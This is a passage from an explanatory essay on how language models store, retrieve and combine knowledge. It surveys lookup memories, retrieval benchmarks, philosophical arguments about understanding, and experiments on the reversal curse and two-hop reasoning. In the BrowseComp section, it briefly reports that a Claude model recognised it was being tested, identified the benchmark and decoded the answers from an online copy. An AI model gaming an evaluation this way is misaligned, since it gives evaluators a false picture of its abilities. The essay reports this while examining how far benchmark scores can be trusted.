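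*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) compares Engram with a mixture of experts. Both models had 27 billion parameters, did the same amount of calculation and trained on 262 billion tokens, but Engram used some of its parameters for a lookup table instead of experts. DeepSeek expected this to help with knowledge, and Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU. But it also scored 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and 2.4 points higher on MATH.

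DeepSeek argues that an ordinary transformer uses its early layers to work out that "Milky" and "Way" together name a galaxy. If the table supplies this, those layers can start on the rest of the problem sooner, as if the network were deeper. Switching the table off after training supports part of this account. The model kept only 29% of its score on trivia, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension tests, where the answers are in the text.

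Engram has as many parameters as the model it beat and also knows more, so its better reasoning isn't clear support for a cognitive core. The design improved reasoning by changing where the knowledge was stored, without reducing the amount. DeepSeek also built a version with 18.5 billion parameters in the table and no extra calculation per token, so this kind of memory can become much larger without adding computation to the rest of the network. But people can't read the table's entries as they can a library's, and adding a new fact takes more training.

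Hadi Pouransari and colleagues at Apple (2025) organised their memory by topic. They sorted training documents into groups, divided those into smaller groups, and gave each group its own block of parameters. A program finds the groups that match a given text and adds their blocks to a small language model. In one test, a model with 160 million parameters, plus 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion, performed about as well as an ordinary model with more than twice as many parameters. The added blocks mainly improved specific knowledge rather than general ability, as one would expect if rare facts go into the bank and common ones stay in the model. Apple is interested in this because a phone can store the whole bank and load only the part it needs.

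Lu and colleagues' Mixture-of-Memories adds three memories to a finished model without changing its weights. Two are neural networks trained to imitate the results of searching Wikipedia, so no actual search is needed. One works from the model's internal signals and the other from the text. For each token, a small program called a router sets how much to rely on each memory and on the original model.

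The third memory is a list of questions with their answers. When a new question arrives, a program finds the most similar one in the list, and the system copies its answer if the program estimates that it can be trusted. Anyone can add an entry without training anything. Lu and colleagues took 200 questions that each model had got wrong and wrote the answers into an empty list. The system then answered almost all of them correctly. But they asked the questions in exactly the same words, so the test shows that the list works when the wording matches, not that it can handle a rephrased question.

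The full system did better than ordinary retrieval on average and was much faster:

| System | Mistral 7B score | Llama 3.1 8B score | Delay before first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.1 | 33.2 | 32 ms | 53 |
| With retrieved passages | 33.4 | 30.3 | 135 ms | 25 |
| With Mixture-of-Memories | 37.1 | 36.8 | 45 ms | 35 |

In these tests, the list held questions and answers from the training sets of the same benchmarks, while ordinary retrieval had only Wikipedia. That may explain much of the difference. In a separate comparison on three benchmarks, the list raised scores by about eight points.

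Mixture-of-Memories also didn't produce a surprising gain in reasoning, as Engram did. On HotpotQA, where a question usually requires facts from two pages, it improved both models by about two points, while retrieved passages improved Mistral by almost nine. The system picks a single entry for each question, so as the list grows, there are more wrong entries it could pick. Lu and colleagues recommend it for targeted updates rather than very large stores.

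### What one vector can't find

In ordinary retrieval, one vector has to represent everything anyone might ask about a passage. Orion Weller and colleagues proved in 2025 that this limits which sets of passages a search can return, however good the embedding model is.

Suppose a search system represents each document as a vector of two numbers with a length of one, so every document is a point on a circle. A question is also a point on the circle, and the search returns the two nearest documents, which are always neighbours. With 46 documents there are 1,035 possible pairs but only 46 pairs of neighbours, so no question can return the other 989. Vectors with more numbers allow more combinations, but however many numbers they have, some pairs become impossible once there are enough documents.

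Weller and colleagues estimated this number by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the test, which no real embedding model can do. Extrapolating from small cases, they found that vectors of 1,024 numbers could handle every pair among about 4 million documents, and vectors of 4,096 numbers every pair among about 250 million. Wikipedia's 45 million passages are well beyond the first figure. Most of those pairs will never be the answer to any question, so the limit matters less for everyday questions than for ones that combine conditions in unusual ways.

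Real embedding models fail much sooner. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like, then asked simple questions such as who likes apples. Exactly two documents answered each question. The leading embedding models found fewer than 20% of the right documents in their first 100 results, and they had trouble even with a version of only 46 documents. An old method that matches words did almost perfectly, because it effectively gives every word its own number in the vector. A language model can also read the question together with each candidate passage, but that is too slow for a whole library.

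### Knowing enough to ask

Matching words fails when the useful page shares no important words with the question. BRIGHT, a 2024 benchmark by Hongjin Su and colleagues, has 1,384 such questions. For some of its mathematics problems, the right page contains a different problem that uses the same theorem. The right page for a question about sharing sweets among children might be about putting balls into boxes. The embedding model with the best score at the time on a standard set of search tests, 59 out of 100, scored only 18.3 on BRIGHT.

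Scores improved by up to 12.2 points when the search program used a language model's reasoning about the question as its query. This works because the model can name a relevant theorem that the question doesn't mention, which it couldn't do if it had never learned of the theorem.

Developers have since trained embedding models on questions of this kind. ReasonIR scored 29.9 on BRIGHT in 2025, or 36.9 when another model reordered its results, and DIVER passed 40 later that year. Some part of the system has to contain the knowledge that connects a question to its page, but that part doesn't have to be the language model. In ReasonIR, the knowledge is in the weights of another neural network.

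Search agents can make up for a poor first query by trying many more. OpenAI's BrowseComp, from April 2025, tests this with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In one example, the task is to find a conference paper given only a range of years and where two of its authors studied as undergraduates. Checking a candidate takes minutes, but there are thousands of them. People who wrote questions also tried to answer each other's, and they gave up on about 70% after two hours.

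| System | Web search | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9% |
| o1 | No | 9.9% |
| Deep research | Yes | 51.5% |

GPT-4.5 held far more obscure facts than GPT-4o but did only slightly better here. Giving GPT-4o web access didn't help much either. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, had no web access but did five times as well as GPT-4o did with it, apparently by working out likely answers from the knowledge it had stored. Deep research, an OpenAI agent trained to keep searching, did far better than any of them.

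Scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic reported 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI reported 89.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro a month later. Some of the benchmark's answers have leaked onto the web, which makes high scores harder to trust. Anthropic found that on two questions its model had guessed that it was taking a test, identified which one, and decoded the answers from an online copy. In other cases the model came across leaked answers, but discounting them barely changed the score.

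These results come from different search engines as well as different models. BrowseComp-Plus, a 2025 version by Zijian Chen and colleagues, removes that problem by giving every agent the same collection of about 100,000 documents. With the same word-matching search program, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly, while Search-R1, a much smaller open model trained to search, answered 3.9%. A better search program raised GPT-5's score to 70.1% with fewer searches, but the choice of model made a much larger difference. GPT-5 has both more knowledge and better reasoning than Search-R1, and this comparison can't show which made it better at using the documents.

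## Is holding text the same as understanding it?

GPT-5 and Search-R1 searched the same documents, but GPT-5 answered about 14 times as many questions correctly. A system can therefore have access to a text without using it well. Some philosophers and linguists argue that even a system that answered every question correctly might not understand what it had read. Whether they're right depends partly on what "understand" means.

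Understanding can mean being able to use knowledge in new cases. A student who can recite Pythagoras' theorem but can't work out how long a ladder needs to be doesn't understand it in this sense. Understanding can also mean that someone's words are tied to things in the world, so a person who understands "coconut" can pick one out from a pile of fruit. Or it can mean the conscious experience of something making sense.

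Tests can settle whether a system uses its knowledge in new cases, as long as the questions are really new. They can settle only part of the dispute about how words connect to things. A test can show whether a model picks out the coconut in a photograph, but philosophers disagree about whether a word needs that kind of link to have meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the answer depends on which theory of meaning one accepts. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished a phrase's reference from its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense because they present the planet in different ways. A model trained only on text may lack reference and still capture something of sense. Behavioural tests alone can't settle whether a system consciously grasps what it says, because one can always ask whether the same behaviour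 could occur without any experience.

### The electric encyclopedia

Brian Cantwell Smith replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in a 1991 review, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He thought they had gone straight from broad ideas about intelligence to the details of a knowledge base, skipping the questions in between about what makes a system's symbols mean anything. An encyclopedia has meaning because people read it, and its meaning still comes from people when it is stored in a computer, even if the program can deduce new sentences from it. Smith wanted a system whose symbols had meaning for the system itself, and he thought this required it to take part in the world the symbols describe.

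He also argued that meaning depends on context and use. For example, you learn very little from a note on a door that reads "back in ten minutes" if you don't know when somebody wrote it.

Smith's argument assumes that meaning has to come from a system's own dealings with the world. A defender of Cyc could reply, as one reader did to Yudkowsky, that enough statements about a label such as G1757 will fit only cats. Those statements could let someone work out what the label refers to, but only if that person already knew about cats. Smith's objection is weaker against the claim that Cyc could use its knowledge, because Cyc could find possible causal chains between mutations and diseases whether or not "mutation" meant anything to it.

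### Watson and the Chinese room

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It had no internet connection and worked from about 200 million pages IBM had loaded in advance. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and Chu-Carroll, 2010) is the team's own overview of the project. For each clue, Watson worked out what kind of answer it needed, searched its pages for candidates, and looked for evidence for and against each one. It then combined the evidence to estimate how likely each candidate was to be right, and buzzed in only if the best estimate was high enough.

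Boris Katz, an MIT researcher who had worked on similar systems, gave most of the credit to the way Watson weighed thousands of candidate answers, rather than to the keyword searches and grammatical analysis that produced them (*The Brains Behind Watson*, MIT Technology Review, 2011).

Watson made a famous mistake in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Both human players answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. The New Atlantis (2011) pointed out that no word in the clue is closely associated with Chicago, and that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports also knows that Toronto isn't in the United States. Watson assigned low confidence to its answer, though, and bet only $947.

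The philosopher John Searle wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson understood nothing, and his argument didn't depend on its mistakes. He concluded that "Symbols are not meanings," as quoted in the blog post *Just FYI*. The argument comes from his 1980 paper *Minds, brains, and programs*, which was about programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't mention this.

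Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He can't read Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back when people pass in other symbols. The symbols they pass in are stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle still doesn't understand any Chinese, and he argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks.

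According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no process inside them does either. Computers give some reason to doubt this. A modern laptop can simulate a 1980s computer, and the simulated computer can open files that the laptop's own programs can't. Searle replied that the two processes in his head would be nothing alike. The English one would know that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one would know only which squiggle follows which. But this reply assumes that the Chinese process knows nothing more, which is the point in dispute. Searle likewise thought his critics had simply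 assumed that the system understands.

The example also makes the work look much easier than it would be. GPT-3 does about two calculations per parameter for each token, or 350 billion in all. At one calculation a second, a man with the rulebook would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could correctly reply that speed makes no difference to the logic, but his argument relies on our finding it obvious that nothing in the room understands, and it's hard to trust that reaction for a process nobody can picture.

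Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't show a limit on what a machine can do with its knowledge, because he assumes the answers are perfect.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by using it, and understanding as working out that intent from the expression. They argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets, because what speakers intend to communicate usually concerns things outside language.

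In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what one of them will reply, then cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with something like "Cool idea, great job!" because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

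*To Dissect an Octopus*, on neonvagabond.xyz, emphasises that Searle's room behaves perfectly without understanding, while the octopus eventually reveals that it doesn't understand. It adds that Bender and Koller meant their story to illustrate what the octopus is missing, not to serve as a test. They did try the bear example on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic, but the blogger Gwern Branwen soon got correct arithmetic from GPT-3 and, after some work on the prompt, reasonable advice about bears. *To Dissect an Octopus* objects that recalling official advice about bears is different from dealing with a new situation.

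Models have improved greatly since then, so Bender and Koller underestimated what training on text could achieve. But the success of today's leading models doesn't refute their main argument, because developers also train these models on pictures and the results of running code. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from such material.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the argument under some common definitions of meaning but not others. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system that deals only with language can't have it. The harder question is whether text contains enough information to recover the link. Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, then asking it to run one. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs.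 Bender and Koller conceded that a model might learn something about the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Java is an easier case than English because a program's output is often text too, whereas English words often refer to physical things, such as coconuts.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus story is most persuasive if words can be tied to things only by causes or information flowing from one to the other. Some philosophers think a matching structure could tie them together instead. Suppose you have a list of the distances between 50 unnamed towns. You can draw a map that is correct except that it may be rotated or mirrored. If somebody then tells you which towns three of the dots represent, and those three aren't in a straight line, you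 can match the remaining dots to their towns.

Something similar seems to work for words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the vectors that language models use for words onto the vectors that vision models use for images, and so use a word to find pictures of what it names. An octopus that had learned the structure from text might then recognise a coconut after seeing only a few other objects with their names. Text would then have supplied most of what the octopus needed, although Bender and Koller could reply that text can't provide those few named objects.

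### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up stored text. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. It could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". A programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

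He compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Both games are brilliant, but neither is evidence that Jones can play chess.

No one could build Block's table. He supposed that there are $10^{15}$ sensible sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

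possible conversations. A more economical table stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so that only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. That still makes $10^{750}$ entries, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. With one entry per atom, the table could handle five sentences from the judge ($10^{75}$ entries) but not six ($10^{90}$). McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time and estimated about $10^{367}$ possible inputs per turn. Over 50 turns, this comes to $10^{18,350}$ (he printed a somewhat smaller figure).

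Block knew that the table was far too big to build. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to converse sensibly, and for that the machine only had to be logically possible. His argument therefore has little bearing on systems that people can build. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, or 2.8 trillion bits, which is about one bit for every 360 of the $10^{15}$ sentences a judge might begin with. That is too little to store a separate reply to each opening sentence, let alone each conversation. If a system this small replies sensibly to nearly anything, it must be working out most of its replies.

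One way around this is to store answers only to common remarks and use tricks for the rest. Block suggested such a mixture, with tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's statements into questions. McDermott replied that nobody had found a short list of tricks that would work. For example, a judge might say "My name is Pradeep" and ask about it later. A program can replace an enormous number of table entries by storing the name and inserting it when needed, but that is ordinary programming. Enough improvements like this would turn the table into a real attempt at AI.

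The calculation also weakens one of Bender and Koller's arguments. They wrote that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up its act without learning meaning. But a system can avoid memorising every pair by learning general rules that produce replies to messages it has never seen, whether or not that counts as learning meaning.

McDermott also questioned Block's premise that the table would obviously be unintelligent. Suppose a program modelled a human mind, and a second program converted it into a table by working out every possible reply in advance. The table would be a faster version of the first program, so McDermott thought that anyone who credited the first program with mental states couldn't simply rule them out for the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic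 behaviour is enough to show this, without looking inside.

### Prediction and compression

In the late 1990s, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that a program taking the Turing test should also have to be reasonably small. According to McDermott, they wanted to make the program compress information about the world, which Block's table doesn't do.

Language models are closely related to compression programs, which is why Morris and colleagues could use compression to measure what a model had memorised. A model's loss, measured in bits, is the average space a compression program needs per token when it uses the model's predictions. Training a model to predict text better is therefore the same as training it to compress text into fewer bits.

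Some argue that compressing text leads to understanding, because the best way to compress something is often to find out what produced it. Suppose a document contains "4,837 × 2,961 = 14,322,357". An eight-digit number that looks random takes about 26 bits to store. A model that can multiply needs almost none, because it can calculate the number from the two factors, and it saves space on every other product too. This is Yudkowsky's point about regenerating knowledge, but counting bits also gives a way to measure it.

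Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in 2023 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mostly on text. It compressed pieces of photographs to 43% of their original size, compared with 59% for PNG, a standard image format. It also compressed recorded speech to 16%, compared with 30% for FLAC, a standard audio format. Chinchilla had evidently learned to pick up patterns in material very unlike its training text. However, these figures leave out the size of the model itself, which was far larger than the files it compressed.

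Good compression is weak evidence that a program has found what produced the text. A zip program compresses English to less than half its size by spotting repeated strings, and nobody thinks it understands English. A language model's better compression could also come largely from spelling, grammar and common phrases, so a low average loss doesn't show how much the model has learned about the world. Experiments that ask models to combine facts that appeared only separately in training test this more directly.

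### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) asked whether something outside a person's head could be part of their mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook, looks up the address in it and goes there too. They argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

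Clark and Chalmers set conditions so that not every book would count. Otto always has the notebook with him and rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically trusts what he finds. They also suggested, more tentatively, that he must have consciously accepted the information in the past.

A searchable library meets some of these conditions. It can always be available, but many systems search it only once per question. A model also shouldn't trust everything it finds there, because retrieved passages made Llama 3.1 8B worse at answering questions. An AI agent's notes are more like Otto's notebook, because the agent wrote them itself.

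Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, treat ease of access as a matter of speed. They argue that a store can work like an agent's working memory, the information it has in mind at each step, only if looking something up takes very little time compared with a step of reasoning. If memory may use a share $\beta$ of the total time, a step takes $r$ seconds and a lookup takes $c$ seconds, the number of lookups the agent can afford per step is

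$$f=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\times\frac{r}{c}$$

For one-second steps, with a tenth of the time for memory, they calculated:

| Where the store and embedding model run | Time per lookup | Lookups per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the agent's own machine | 0.12 ms | 953 |
| Store on the machine, embedding model online | 202 ms | 0.55 |
| Both online | 312 ms | 0.36 |

By this standard, Otto's notebook is long-term memory, because finding a page takes seconds.

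They also gave agents a fixed amount of time for memory and varied only the store's speed. With the fastest store, the agents never repeated an action. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, they repeated an average of 7.2 out of 12 actions. But at that speed they didn't have time for even one lookup, so the result mostly shows that agents forget things when they can't access the store.

Fast retrieval wasn't enough either. In another experiment, agents saved up to 17 notes during a task but searched them only once, and that search returned at most eight. The results left out some stored facts that the agents needed. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that a fast store can become working memory only if the software makes the agent consult it.

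Clark and Chalmers assume that anything that does the job of memory is memory. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that a mind can depend on something without that thing being part of it. Measuring speed can't settle this disagreement, and Khan and Lipizzi make their claim only for people who already define memory by what it does.

Even if the notebook is part of Otto's memory, it doesn't explain how he understands the writing in it. He understands it because he can read, knows what a museum is and knows how to find a street. If someone who couldn't read English found the notebook, they would have the address but wouldn't know where the museum was.

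## Do models combine what they have read or only repeat it?

A language model may recite a sentence from its training text without understanding it, or it may be able to use the sentence to answer questions it has never seen. Researchers can test which is true if they know what the model has read. With ordinary web text they usually don't, because the answer to a seemingly new question may be on some page from pretraining. They therefore invent facts, and either train a small model on little else or teach the facts to an existing model by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

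### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then asked the model questions in both directions, such as who Daphne Barrington is and who directed the film.

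| Order in the training text | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training it on additional facts stated in both orders didn't help. Yet models such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the statement is in their input.

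Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When they asked it to name the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

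Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in 2023. Their models couldn't name an invented person even when given all six facts in that person's biography, unless the training text had put facts before the name. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next one 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

The likely cause is that these models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. Training on text that puts Daphne Barrington's name before her film teaches a model to predict the film from her name, but not her name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which learns to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%, and fine-tuning Llama in a different way added about 70 points.

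In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The models did far better on questions that reversed the order in which a fact was originally stated. The researchers argue that more ordinary text won't solve models' difficulty with these questions, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

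### Facts a model can recite but not use

A model can also fail when the question follows the order of the text. In another paper from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. One question was which city Anya Briar Forger was born in, and the correct answer was Princeton.

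When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but got only 33% of those right. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the text didn't solve the problem. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, the models answered 96.6% of the questions correctly.

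To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple program to read facts from a model's internal signals partway through a biography. With single biographies, the program could identify the employer from the signals just after a person's name only about 2% of the time. It could do so reliably only just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, home town, university and field of study works for Meta, without linking the job to Anya. A question that gives only her name leaves out most of what the model needs. With five shuffled biographies, only her name always came before the other facts, and it was enough to identify all of them.

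Models probably have less trouble with real training text than they did with the single biographies. Giving some people varied biographies also helped the models answer questions about people who had only one. Including the questions in pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, raised the score on single biographies to 86.6%. Models are therefore most likely to fail on facts that appear in only one or two wordings, as many rarely mentioned facts do.

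### Doing something with a stored fact

Allen-Zhu and Li next took models that could already give nearly everyone's birth date and field of study, and asked them questions that need one more step. For example, was Anya born in an even month? Her birthday is in October, the tenth month, so the answer is yes. They also gave each of 100 fields of study an invented score and asked the models to compare the scores of two people's fields.

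They fine-tuned the models on examples about 50,000 people and tested them on another 50,000. Some models had to answer immediately, while others first wrote down the stored fact, such as "October".

| Task | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the stored fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose field has the higher score? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
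| What is the difference between the scores? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Even the 95.3% is less impressive than it looks, since there are only 12 months to sort into odd and even. After training on examples about 10,000 people, models that answered without first writing out the relevant fact were right just 76% of the time. On the comparison of fields, they were still barely better than guessing after 2.5 million examples. Training on answers that included the written fact hardly helped when the models later had to answer without writing it.

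Models don't always need to write down intermediate steps. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing the sum, but the numbers were in its input. When it had to compare the birth dates of people born between 1900 and 1910 without writing them down, it scored 52.3%, close to guessing, although it could give the dates correctly when asked. The difficulty seems to come from recalling a fact and using it in the same step.

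### Combining facts from two documents

The same difficulty appears when a question needs two stored facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, facts about invented couples. For example, one document stated that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models practised on 450 other sets of facts, then were tested on 243 sets whose facts they had learned only separately.

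The models learned the individual facts and did well on questions that combined them when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than guessing.

The order of the network's layers doesn't seem to explain the failure. A transformer passes signals through its layers once to produce the next token, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in one layer and the spouse's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer, the model finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But about half the pairs of facts should be in the right order by chance, and the models did much worse than that. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training lower layers on the marriages and higher ones on the birthplaces, which made almost no difference.

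They suspect instead that the model has two incompatible ways of representing Hay. It learns Hay as a word to produce from the marriage and as a word to read from the birthplace. Once the model has written "Hay", it can read the word back. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis and reports a remedy, which is to store new facts in the form in which the model reads them. The model combines facts stored this way more often than facts it already knew.

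The problem also occurs with real facts. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often identify the linking person or thing correctly but don't use it in their later layers.

Models can sometimes combine facts without writing out their reasoning, though. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, which the model already knew about from pretraining. They then asked who created her favourite language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing any steps first. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, such as who created Scala, so it combined roughly a third of the pairs it could have. Nobody has explained why models combine a new fact with an old one better than they combine two new ones.

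Putting both new facts in the same training document also helped, but this is weaker evidence that models combine facts, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing together can learn to link them directly.

### Who presented the film?

A single sentence can also contain several relationships. In *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that had learned a sentence could identify who did what in it. They fine-tuned ten models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on ten wordings of each of 500 invented facts, such as "Film director Paxton presented a new movie concept to producer Helen and actor Blake." They then had the models complete new sentences about the same facts. One described a director who had pitched the idea to Helen and Blake, and the correct completion was "Paxton."

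The models completed 76–87% of the training sentences exactly, but only 10–24% of the new test sentences. Ma and colleagues added 30% of the test sentences to the training text to check whether the unfamiliar format had caused the low scores. Scores on the remaining test sentences rose by 4 to 12 points, but the best models still got only 31%. They concluded that the models relied mainly on surface memorization.

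The low scores may have a narrower cause. The researchers split each training sentence at its first verb, so a model was given an opening such as "Film director Paxton presented" and trained to produce the rest. It was trained to produce Helen and Blake after Paxton, but the test asked for Paxton after Helen and Blake, which is close to the reversal curse. The sentence also wasn't in the model's input during the test, so a low score doesn't show that the model would misunderstand the sentence when reading it. The experiment does show that a model can learn a sentence almost word for word and still be unable to answer a simple question about it.

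### Working out a fact that nobody stated

In other experiments, models inferred something that wasn't in any training document. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities meaningless names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another place. For example, one gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. They used only places at least 2,000 kilometres from the city and added small errors to the distances, so the model couldn't just match a figure it remembered.

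The distance from Sydney puts City 50337, which was Paris, somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A circle around another place would normally cross the first at two points, and a third circle would pick out one of them. The models never had several distances in their input at once to do this calculation. Even so, the fine-tuned models correctly named the cities 56% of the time on average when asked. They could also answer questions about the cities' local food.

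Models could also infer functions and coin biases this way. After seeing only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, they could often write its definition, such as $x+14$, and calculate an input from an output. In another test, GPT-3.5 models trained on simulated flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. In 22 of 24 cases, the probabilities the models gave were enough to identify the coin they had trained on.

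These results differ from the reversal curse because the training rewarded something different. A model that treats City 50337 as another name for Paris can predict thousands of distances from geography it has already learned, which is probably easier than memorizing each one. In the reversal curse, learning that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington doesn't help the model predict "Daphne Barrington is the director of" any better.

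Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the ability was unreliable. Models had more trouble with complicated functions, and their training text contained thousands of clues and almost no irrelevant material. In ordinary pretraining, the clues to an unstated fact may be few and far apart. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models, which may mean that larger models are better at this.

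### Rewriting a small library

If models learn best from many statements of the same fact, a developer can write more such statements. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with 265 articles and short books, totaling about 1.3 million tokens. They tested Llama 3 8B on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, such as what a named author thinks about a subject in a named article.

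Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse. Training on paraphrases of them helped, but the gains were small and soon slowed. A method called EntiGraph prompts GPT-4 to list the important people, places and ideas in a text, then to write about how each pair and many groups of three are related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the originals contain.

| System | Correct answers |
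|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 39.5% |
| After training on EntiGraph's text | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with a search program | 60.4% |
| Trained on EntiGraph's text, with a search program | 62.6% |

The training gave 80% of the improvement that searching the original texts did. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the method as a way for models to learn from collections of text that would otherwise be too small.

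The small model didn't simply copy knowledge from GPT-4, which might have added some of its own to the new text. Without the articles, GPT-4 scored 51.3%, less than the small model did after training.

Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model that treats facts as links. Suppose one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C. Training on these passages may teach a language model both links but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph adds text stating the missing link, so the language model can memorize it. This text can only add what follows from the originals, so the benefit should eventually level off.

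It also means that GPT-4 did some of the combining while it had the text in its input, and Llama then stored the results. That is useful, but it's different from reading a book once and working out the connections oneself.

### Learning a text or having it in front of you

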